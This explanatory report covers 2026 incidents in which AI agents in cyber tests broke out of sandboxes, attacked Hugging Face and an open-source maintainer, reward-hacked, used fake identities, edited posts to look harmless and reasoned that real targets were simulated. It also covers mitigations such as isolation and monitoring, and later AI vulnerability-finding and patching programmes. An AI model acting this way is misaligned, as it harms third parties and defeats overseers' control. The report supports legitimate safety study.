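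However, switching off the filters doesn't remove a model's safety training, and models without filters behave very differently from each other. AISI later put eight of them through the same simulated hacking exercises. The share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider ranged from 0% to 60%.

Models also cross boundaries when nobody has asked them to hack anything. Anthropic simulated ordinary programming and data work in which a model could finish its task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 tried to do so in about 60% of runs, while the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 did not try in any. An instruction to attack one target explains why a model uses hacking techniques, but it doesn't explain why the model uses them against somebody else's systems.

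### Tasks that agents could not solve as intended

OpenAI's July test contained many tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, despite many attempts. These tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of those the agents discussed in their messages to each other. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

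The true number of impossible tasks could be higher, since the benchmark creators' estimate works out to about 270 to 360. If that estimate is right, models must have obtained some of the flags another way, such as by exploiting a different flaw or cheating.

OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to measure its models' maximum ability. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the other agents' discussions.

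AISI's test had a similar fault. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it seem, wrongly, that the agent could solve the task only by going out of scope. But agents also went out of scope in runs where they had all the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so models don't break the rules only when a task seems impossible.

Giving a model permission to stop can help, as Anthropic found in experiments with its internal research model, whose target shut down partway through the test. Researchers replayed the run with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. When the replay started at the point where the model found its target gone, the model gave up within four turns (rounds of reasoning and action) every time. When the replay started later, while the model was already debating whether the internet was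 real, the model gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

### What OpenAI's models learned in training

Reward hacking means earning the score by a route that the test's designers did not intend. OpenAI's agents were attempting it when they broke into Hugging Face.

Models can learn this habit from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader scores each attempt. The training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, even if that was cheating.

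OpenAI found examples of this when it reviewed the training of the models involved in the July attack. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it exploited a flaw in the set-up to reach the original and copied it. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time. Both received a positive score.

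Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, though most of it was milder than the incident itself, such as finding answers on public websites. In one of those runs, agents also became more likely to probe systems outside their task and to share data with other agents without permission. Some agents tried to hide their cheating from the automatic graders, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers.

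These trends show that training strengthened the behaviour, but not that it caused the attack on Hugging Face. An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence of cause. Researchers trained Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 flawed tasks that models had cheated on, or could have. They then put the altered model in a simplified simulation of the attack, in which it could not complete its task honestly. It attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. The original Opus 4.8 and seven other Anthropic production models never did.

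The task alone was not enough to cause an attack, since all of the models faced the same impossible task. But the researchers deliberately concentrated bad tasks in the altered model's training, so the result shows what reward hacking can do rather than how much it contributed in July.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to operational failures, because Claude had written that the systems it was attacking were simulated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) withdrew that explanation in September, after researchers had tested it.

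The researchers mainly used resampling. They restarted a model from a chosen point in the record of an incident, altered the evidence it saw and checked whether its actions changed. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought its targets were fake, evidence that they were real should have stopped it.

Researchers replayed the point at which Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its malicious package, adding signs that the internet was real, such as genuine security certificates. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, roughly the same as before.

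Mythos 5 could also recognise evidence that a system was real. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

Because of these results, Anthropic now calls the model's reasoning biased and its behaviour reckless. Tools for examining the model's internal activity gave weak signs that it had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive.

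One line in the record stating plainly that the host was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package by its original route. In 22% of replays with that line, the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company it was attacking was real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Researchers tested this by making it more obvious either that the company was real or that it had not given permission.

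| What researchers added to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 still used the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A message from the test's operator prohibiting access | 0% |

So information about permission affected Opus 4.7's behaviour far more than information about whether the company was real. The missing scope in Anthropic's tests therefore looks like a serious mistake, at least for this model.

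Resampling has limits. Another Claude model had to invent the replies from outside systems, and a replayed model may continue bad behaviour because the record already contains it. Anthropic also relied on AI graders to classify the results. These problems affect both the original and altered replays, so the differences between them are more reliable than the exact rates.

Anthropic's July explanation was still partly right, since the open connection was necessary for the attacks.

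### The two October studies of AISI's incident

In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. AISI summarised its findings in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) and gave the details in a longer technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). For the technical report, the researchers replayed the incident from just before the model submitted its code.

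When an agent's record grows too long, its software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, when asked, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked every time, even after 16 edits. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

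As with Opus 4.7, a prohibition had a much larger effect than any number of facts about the maintainer. But a model that violates a direct prohibition 12% of the time is still dangerous when it has internet access.

Six of the seven models that AISI tested this way showed the same gap between words and actions; only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. Because of this gap, testers can't reliably predict whether a model will take an action by asking it whether the action is harmful.

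Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, but human programmers use such files too. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was fake. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers think the most likely cause is a drive to complete tasks, but they had no access to the model's training.

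Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine runs in which Mythos 5 went out of scope. Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities to pressure the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic judged its own four incidents less harshly in September, when it found that Claude had never tried to conceal its actions. But in AISI's test, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

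### How often other models do the same

AISI and Anthropic also built new simulated exercises to find out how common this behaviour is. AISI used 100 scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic gave models tasks that they could solve only by going out of scope, and counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity or deceiving a person.

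| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: took a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 22% |
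| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not tested | 21% |

Anthropic's rates are higher partly because it counted more kinds of action. It also had another AI model run the exercises and try to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such actions would occur in normal use.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in both tests, but in Anthropic's test they did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 was unusually bad, so improving on it doesn't prove that Anthropic's models are steadily getting safer. Anthropic warns against using its test to rank models precisely.

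A low rate can also reflect a lack of skill or opportunity. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the reasons they wrote down were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. The newer Claude models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's score of 0% is therefore less reassuring than the same score for Opus 5.5.

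### How awareness of being tested limits these results

Models can often tell that they are in a test, and this can bias the results. A model may look more dangerous than it is if it attacks because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and expects to hurt nobody, or safer than it is if it behaves well because it thinks someone is testing its alignment.

Both problems affect the figures above. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% figure may be too high. In Anthropic's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had written, correctly, that the environment was fake.

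Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. The newer models' lower attack rates could come from better training, better recognition of tests, or both. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell which. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on this.

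This problem has appeared before. In about 29% of records, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

The real incidents are valuable evidence because the targets were not simulated. Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated, but real systems installed its malicious package. A model that would never knowingly harm a real person is still unsafe if it cannot reliably recognise when a person is real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, especially since some models say this during ordinary use.

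### Network isolation

Isolation limits the harm whatever causes a model's behaviour. Anthropic's new rules make offline testing the default and require testers to check the isolation before every test. Testers should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. AISI is adding finer controls over which parts of the internet an agent can reach.

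In July, OpenAI's agents were already meant to be offline, but unknown flaws let them get online. OpenAI is therefore adding independent barriers, so that a flaw in one does not expose everything else. It has also banned high-risk tests from reaching the live internet, directly or through another service.

None of the three has published measurements of how much these changes reduce escapes. Isolation is still the best protection against the accidents in Irregular's tests, because it would have worked even if every model had behaved badly.

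### Stated scope

Anthropic now asks testers to state in every set of instructions which systems and actions are in scope. They should write limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims like "You do not have internet access". The order still applies if the model turns out to have internet access, whereas a false claim may make the model doubt the rest of what it has read.

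An instruction can lose some of its effect within a few turns. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the test's scope just before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When the model had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Testers may therefore need to repeat the reminder during a long run, although Anthropic has not reported testing repeated reminders.

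OpenAI reports a larger effect from the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, this combination reduced its models' tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of the usual level. The experiments don't show how much of the reduction came from the instructions alone.

Testers should always give clear instructions, since writing them takes almost no effort. But agents went out of scope in 10 of AISI's 122 runs even though AISI had named the permitted targets.

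### Solvable tasks and a way to stop

Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution, and AISI is adding checks that agents can solve its tasks in the intended way. These steps should remove one of the main pressures behind the July attack on Hugging Face.

It is harder to apply to a test of maximum ability. If OpenAI removed all 198 unsolved tasks from ExploitGym, it would also remove any that a better model could solve, which are the most useful for measuring progress. The benchmark's designers could instead solve a task themselves to prove that it is solvable, but this is slow for difficult exploits.

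A working command for giving up is an easier protection to provide, and it doesn't require anyone to know in advance which tasks are impossible. The experiment with Anthropic's research model supports this approach, though only for one model in one incident. However, a model that can stop without penalty may give up on tasks it could have solved, and testers would then underestimate its ability.

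### Live monitoring

Most of the testers in these incidents did not learn what their agents had done until days or months later. Anthropic now runs a monitor that looks for attempts to leave the test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that such monitors reliably caught the behaviour when it tried them on records of its incidents. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

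Both companies ran these checks on incidents they already understood, so the monitors may do worse on a new kind of attack. Monitors also need staff to act on their alarms. OpenAI's staff received an alarm in June and advised that the test did not need to stop. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

A model's written reasoning can help a monitor or mislead it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records afterwards, flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't see the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated. In the research model's case, though, the monitor caught the attack only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. Testers who rely on only a model's reasoning or only its actions will therefore miss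 some attacks.

### Rules for outside testers

Anthropic briefly paused its own cyber tests and also paused outside organisations' tests of its unreleased models. It has asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its rules on isolation, scope, solvable tasks and monitoring. Outside tests have since resumed, and Anthropic says it follows the same rules itself.

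These rules address the confusion over who was responsible for the internet connection in Irregular's tests. They are also more demanding than a general promise to test safely, because an outsider could check whether a test had a stated scope or a live monitor. Anthropic has not published any results from tests run under the rules.

### Alignment training

To make a model less willing to attack, developers have to change how they train it, because isolation and monitoring don't do that. Both companies are starting by addressing flawed training tasks. In April 2026, before the July discoveries, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as reward hacking or broken instructions, and returned them to training only after fixing them. But it later found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about bad tasks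 as false alarms.

Anthropic has some evidence that better training helps. It built 12 simulated scenarios that encourage biased reasoning and scored models on them from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Adding more alignment exercises to training also lowered the score. But the earlier Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, so the trend has not been steady. The scores could also be affected by whether the models recognised that they were being tested.

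Anthropic could not find a single cause of Mythos 5's behaviour. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in its training but did not become more common as training went on, whereas OpenAI found that cheating increased. The lack of an increase makes it harder for Anthropic to know which part of the training to fix.

OpenAI plans to penalise unsafe behaviour more consistently during training and to intervene when that behaviour passes set limits. It also plans to test models for misalignment, including those it never intends to release, such as the research model behind most of the July attack.

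Outsiders can check little of this work. *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions*, a comment published by the University of Surrey, calls for independent scrutiny of how companies train their models. METR's review of Anthropic's four incidents may provide some of that scrutiny. Anthropic has agreed to give METR records from outside the period of the incidents and to let its staff share confidential information.

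## What defensive work have AI developers done with their own models?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use their models to search for flaws in other people's software and in their own systems, and to write patches. They also supply models and tools to others for defensive work. Published counts of flaws are more trustworthy when a company has fixed the flaws in its own product, because it has then confirmed that they were real. A model's reports of flaws in other people's code are only estimates until someone checks them.

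| Activity | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching other people's code | Scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects | Big Sleep | Research on operating systems and browsers |
| Searching its own systems | Promise to scan any open-source package it adopts | Big Sleep and CodeMender | Company-wide search after the Hugging Face break-in |
| Supplying models and tools | Project Glasswing and Claude Security | OSS-Fuzz | Codex Security (formerly Aardvark) and Daybreak |
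| Writing patches | Suggested fixes in Claude Security | CodeMender | Patch the Planet |

### Big Sleep

Big Sleep is the oldest of these AI programmes. Google's *A summer of security* describes it as an agent developed by Project Zero and Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. In 2024 it found a memory error in the database SQLite, and SQLite's developers fixed the error before it affected users, according to iTnews' *Google's Big Sleep security AI agent foils bug exploitation*. ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* reports that Google called this the first previously unknown memory error found by an AI agent in widely used software, and acknowledged that AI tools had already found other kinds of flaw.

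In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. Google said that only attackers had known about it, according to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Google found the flaw by combining Big Sleep with information from its team that tracks hackers, according to Google Cloud. SQLite's developers fixed this flaw too. SecurityWeek reported in *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* that Google would not explain how it had stopped the attack. The flaw and its fix are public, but the claim that attackers were about to use it depends on Google's word.

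### How Project Glasswing works

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic supplies its model Claude Mythos Preview, and its partners use it to search for vulnerabilities, mostly in software that they build or maintain. Anthropic announced the project on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners: the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations responsible for important software. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block misuse.

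Anthropic gives its partners free credits worth up to $100 million in total. Once partners have used these up, it charges them $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. Anthropic also donated $2.5 million to two open-source security groups, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

The $2.5 million may not have been new money. Three weeks earlier, *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2026) had announced that Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI would together give $12.5 million, which the same two groups would manage. An equal split would be $2.5 million per company.

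### What Glasswing's partners found

Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had confirmed.

Cloudflare, which provides network and security services to many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team thought the model made fewer false reports than human testers do. This is Cloudflare's own assessment, but the company had to deal with the reports, so it had little reason to want false ones.

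The 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 are firmer evidence, because Mozilla accepted that each one needed a fix. A Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches is less direct evidence, because Anthropic does not say how many of the patches came from the model's findings. The model also helped one partner bank with a different kind of defence, detecting and stopping a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

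Confidentiality agreements initially limited what partners could publish. Anthropic relaxed these limits in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Cloudflare and Mozilla have both published their own accounts, and Gwern's *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory* lists them.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, criticised Anthropic for asking the public to trust figures without releasing the details behind them, and found it strange that so few of the flaws had patches. Anthropic withheld the details because publishing an unpatched flaw would put users at risk. That is a good reason to keep individual flaws private, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic could not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had checked. The criticism applies much less to Mozilla's 271 flaws, because Mozilla released those fixes itself.

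### Glasswing in late 2026

In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access.

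By late 2026, Glasswing was becoming part of a permanent access scheme. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security professionals models with fewer cyber safeguards, and divided it into three levels. Glasswing's members are moving to the most tightly controlled level, Specialized Access, and can use newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They keep their existing access, but Anthropic reviews every new applicant for this level in depth with the US government (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Individual researchers can apply only for the Defense Access level.

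### Anthropic's own search of open-source software

Separately from its partners, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May, the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. People had checked less than a third of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,094 were real and serious.

Anthropic used the results of those checks to predict that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would turn out to be real and serious. The prediction assumes that the unchecked reports are as likely to be real and serious as the checked ones. If reviewers started with the most convincing reports, the true number would be lower.

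One confirmed flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a fake bank site would look genuine. The flaw, CVE-2026-5194, now has a patch. Five months after Glasswing began, however, the security firm VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings and only 202 fixes.

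### OpenAI's search of other people's software

OpenAI has also searched widely used operating systems and browsers for vulnerabilities. Its *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports results up to June, and the evidence for them varies.

| Software | What OpenAI reported | Evidence that the flaws are real |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | Hundreds of possible flaws | The model wrote 24 exploits that give a user extra privileges and 8 that leak information from memory |
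| FreeBSD | 34 flaws | OpenAI's researchers confirmed them |
| OpenBSD | A 23-year-old use-after-free flaw that gives an ordinary user full control | OpenAI's researchers reproduced it |
| Chrome's V8 component | Five exploitable flaws | Three had fixes within days of the mistakes entering the code |
| Safari | More than ten exploitable flaws | OpenAI's own account |
| Firefox | One flaw, CVE-2026-8390 | Mozilla patched it |

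GPT-5.5 found the Firefox flaw during a safety test in which OpenAI was assessing the model's abilities. Mozilla released a patch two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which hackers demonstrate new exploits. Five of the six teams that had registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, and nobody demonstrated a Firefox exploit there. OpenAI says the patch prompted the withdrawals. If so, several teams had probably been relying on the same flaw, and reporting the model's finding led Mozilla to fix a flaw that people already knew how to exploit.

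In August, OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with extra security training, to find two more flaws in V8 that an attacker could combine to escape one of its layers of isolation. Google has fixed one of them, CVE-2026-15903. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) also reports more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker extra privileges. OpenAI has not named the system, so outsiders can't check this number.

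### Aardvark and Codex Security

OpenAI launched Aardvark as a private test in 2025 and renamed it Codex Security in March 2026. It looks for flaws in a customer's code and runs on OpenAI's general-purpose models. It first reads the whole project and writes a threat model, a description of what the software needs to protect and where an attacker might get in. Then it examines the project's past code changes and each new one. When it finds a possible flaw, it tries to trigger the flaw in a sandbox. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, then writes a patch for a person to review.

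OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* reports that the tool found 92% of the flaws in a set of test projects, including some flaws that OpenAI had planted. This figure doesn't measure false reports, and a tool could find nearly every real flaw while also reporting many that don't exist. OpenAI later said that it had more than halved the rate of false reports during the private test, but did not give the rate.

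The tool's published totals are large, but few are counts of confirmed flaws. In the 30 days before the March launch, it reported 792 findings that it rated critical and 10,561 that it rated high-severity, all in its test customers' code. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* also lists 14 CVEs for flaws that OpenAI had found in open-source software, two of which someone else had also reported. The CVEs are better evidence because they refer to specific flaws that outsiders can look up.

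By June, Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases, and people had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). The same announcement reports over 500,000 findings that an automatic check judged to be fixed. Neither figure shows how many of the findings were flaws that an attacker could have used.

### Claude Security

Anthropic's equivalent product, Claude Security, scans a company's code and suggests fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, by Anthropic's count. Anthropic says this went faster than patching open-source software largely because customers were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

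Since August, the scans have run on Claude Mythos 5, a model that most customers cannot use directly. The customer picks the code and receives a list of findings, each with a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a customer who receives only findings cannot ask the model to write an exploit.

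The design reduces the risk, but a list of unpatched flaws is also useful to an attacker. Anthropic intends the tool for code that the customer owns. That limit is hard to enforce for open-source software, since anyone can copy a public project into their own account.

### Access for security professionals and vendors

Some defenders need to work with a model directly, for example to analyse malware or test whether a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI gives them access through Daybreak, a wider programme that it launched on 11 May 2026 (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*). Daybreak has had two levels since August. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters, and Daybreak Red offers models with special security training.

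OpenAI tested the models at both access levels on requests for advanced techniques, such as getting past a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, carried out 2.0% of these requests with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Red, carried out 95.0%. Removing the filters therefore made almost no difference to how GPT-5.6 Sol handled these requests, because its training still led it to refuse. OpenAI verifies users' identities and monitors their work, and since September it has required individual users to log in with a physical security key.

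OpenAI and Anthropic also reach defenders through security vendors. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes vendors building its models into products that their customers already use. Only the vendor has access to the model. In October, Anthropic was accepting applications from approved firms whose staff use Claude to do security work for customers, but not yet applications for products that customers would operate themselves.

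Most of the funding for these programmes is credit for using the developers' own models. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. In August, Anthropic added $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, on top of the $100 million for Glasswing. Maintainers can use credits to search for more vulnerabilities and draft patches, but not to hire someone to review the results.

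### CodeMender and patches for open-source projects

Google's CodeMender focuses on fixing vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind (2025) announced it in October 2025 and said that it had "upstreamed" 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, which normally means that the projects had accepted them. Some projects had up to 4.5 million lines of code. CodeMender can also rewrite working code so that a whole class of flaw can no longer occur.

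A bad patch can break software that people depend on, so one of CodeMender's components compares the old code with the new to look for unintended changes. CodeMender then corrects any mistakes. SecurityWeek reports that Google also reviewed every patch before submitting it.

In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service. When the fuzzer finds a crash, it passes the details to CodeMender, which works out the cause and writes a patch. Google then checks that the patched program still builds, no longer crashes and passes its other tests. False reports are rare because the model starts from a real crash.

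The service is limited to memory errors in C and C++ programs. Kilian and Ingram explain in *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) that Google's engineers review each patch during the test period, and that Google sends nothing to projects that restrict AI-written code. They do not say how many patches maintainers have accepted.

OpenAI has published such a figure for Patch the Planet, which it started in June 2026 with the security firm Trail of Bits. The firm's engineers ask each project's maintainers what help they want, use OpenAI's models to look for flaws, and check every finding by hand before reporting it. OpenAI says the models still produce many false reports. The engineers also write and test the patches. Curl and Python were among the first projects to join.

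The models have also helped the engineers build conventional tools. In less than a day, GPT-5.5-Cyber set up a fuzzing system that Trail of Bits estimates would have taken people at least several weeks. Another system looks for mistakes elsewhere that resemble those in old CVEs, much as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Ghostscript.

By November 2026, the initiative covered 65 projects. The programme's web page, OpenAI's *Daybreak*, lists 1,885 issues, including some that nobody had yet confirmed, and 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458 (69%). Some of the other patches may still be waiting for a decision. The accepted patches are the best evidence of useful work, because people outside OpenAI decided to add them to their software.

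### Searching their own systems

A developer can search its own systems without asking permission and can order its staff to fix any vulnerabilities it finds. Kotsovinos and Flynn say Google has used Big Sleep and CodeMender to protect its own systems, including Chrome, but they give no counts.

OpenAI has published the most detail. In 2025 it was already running Aardvark on its internal code. Aardvark found issues including a critical login flaw that affected the separation between customers, and OpenAI's security team patched this and others within hours.

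The break-in at Hugging Face made the work more urgent, since agents had also taken control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems. In July, OpenAI said it would accept slower research while it patched the flaws, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI's president, Brockman, admits in *The Defender's Window* that the company had underestimated what its models could do to real systems. He writes that models now check code before release, look for routes an attacker could take through the company's network, and do the first assessment of almost all security alerts.

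OpenAI also brought together more than 250 people for an emergency search of its systems, covering over 100 areas of its services. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Some of these may already have been known, because OpenAI combined its existing reports and the new findings in one list.

OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* gives figures on the quality of the findings. Agents identified 37% of them as duplicates. Agents reproduced 19.5% of the findings they tried to reproduce in running software. Some of the other tests failed because a component was missing or the settings were wrong, so those findings may still be real. Of the findings that had been through this testing, 0.81% were false reports. OpenAI does not give the total number of findings, so readers can't work out from these percentages how many real flaws it had.

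Codex wrote all the patches, and OpenAI had to undo only 0.53% of them. Staff later found that some patches were in the code but had not yet reached all the machines that needed them. OpenAI now tests fixes again after installation.

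## Do the flaws that AI finds get fixed?

Companies fix many of the flaws that AI finds in their own code, but open-source projects are slower. By November 2026, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic also causes some of the delay, because it has confirmed many flaws that it has not yet reported.

### Anthropic's open-source findings in May 2026

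By 22 May, Claude Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202, judged 1,587 to be real, and confirmed 1,094 of the real ones as high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

The 1,094 confirmed flaws, 530 reports and 75 patches are not successive stages of one process, because some of the 530 had not been reviewed. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send findings straight away, and it had sent 1,129 unreviewed reports, 175 of which the model had rated high or critical. Only about 355 of the 530 had therefore been reviewed. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 high or critical flaws but had not yet reported them.

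Press coverage sometimes mixed up the stages. The technology news site TNW gave the figure of 1,094 serious flaws and then wrote "Only 97 have been patched", but the 97 included flaws of every severity.

### What had changed by November

Anthropic's public dashboard gives totals for all severities, which are easier to compare over time.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
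| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Maintainer replied | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Over the same period, the share of reports that received a reply fell from 91% to 71%. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, so the figures don't measure how many users have installed the fix.

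### VulnCheck's review

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, gave a much harsher assessment in November. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he found only 217 fixes among the 37,966 candidates, or 0.6%. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports Garrity's conclusion that the work of checking findings is shifting onto the maintainers whom Glasswing promised to help.

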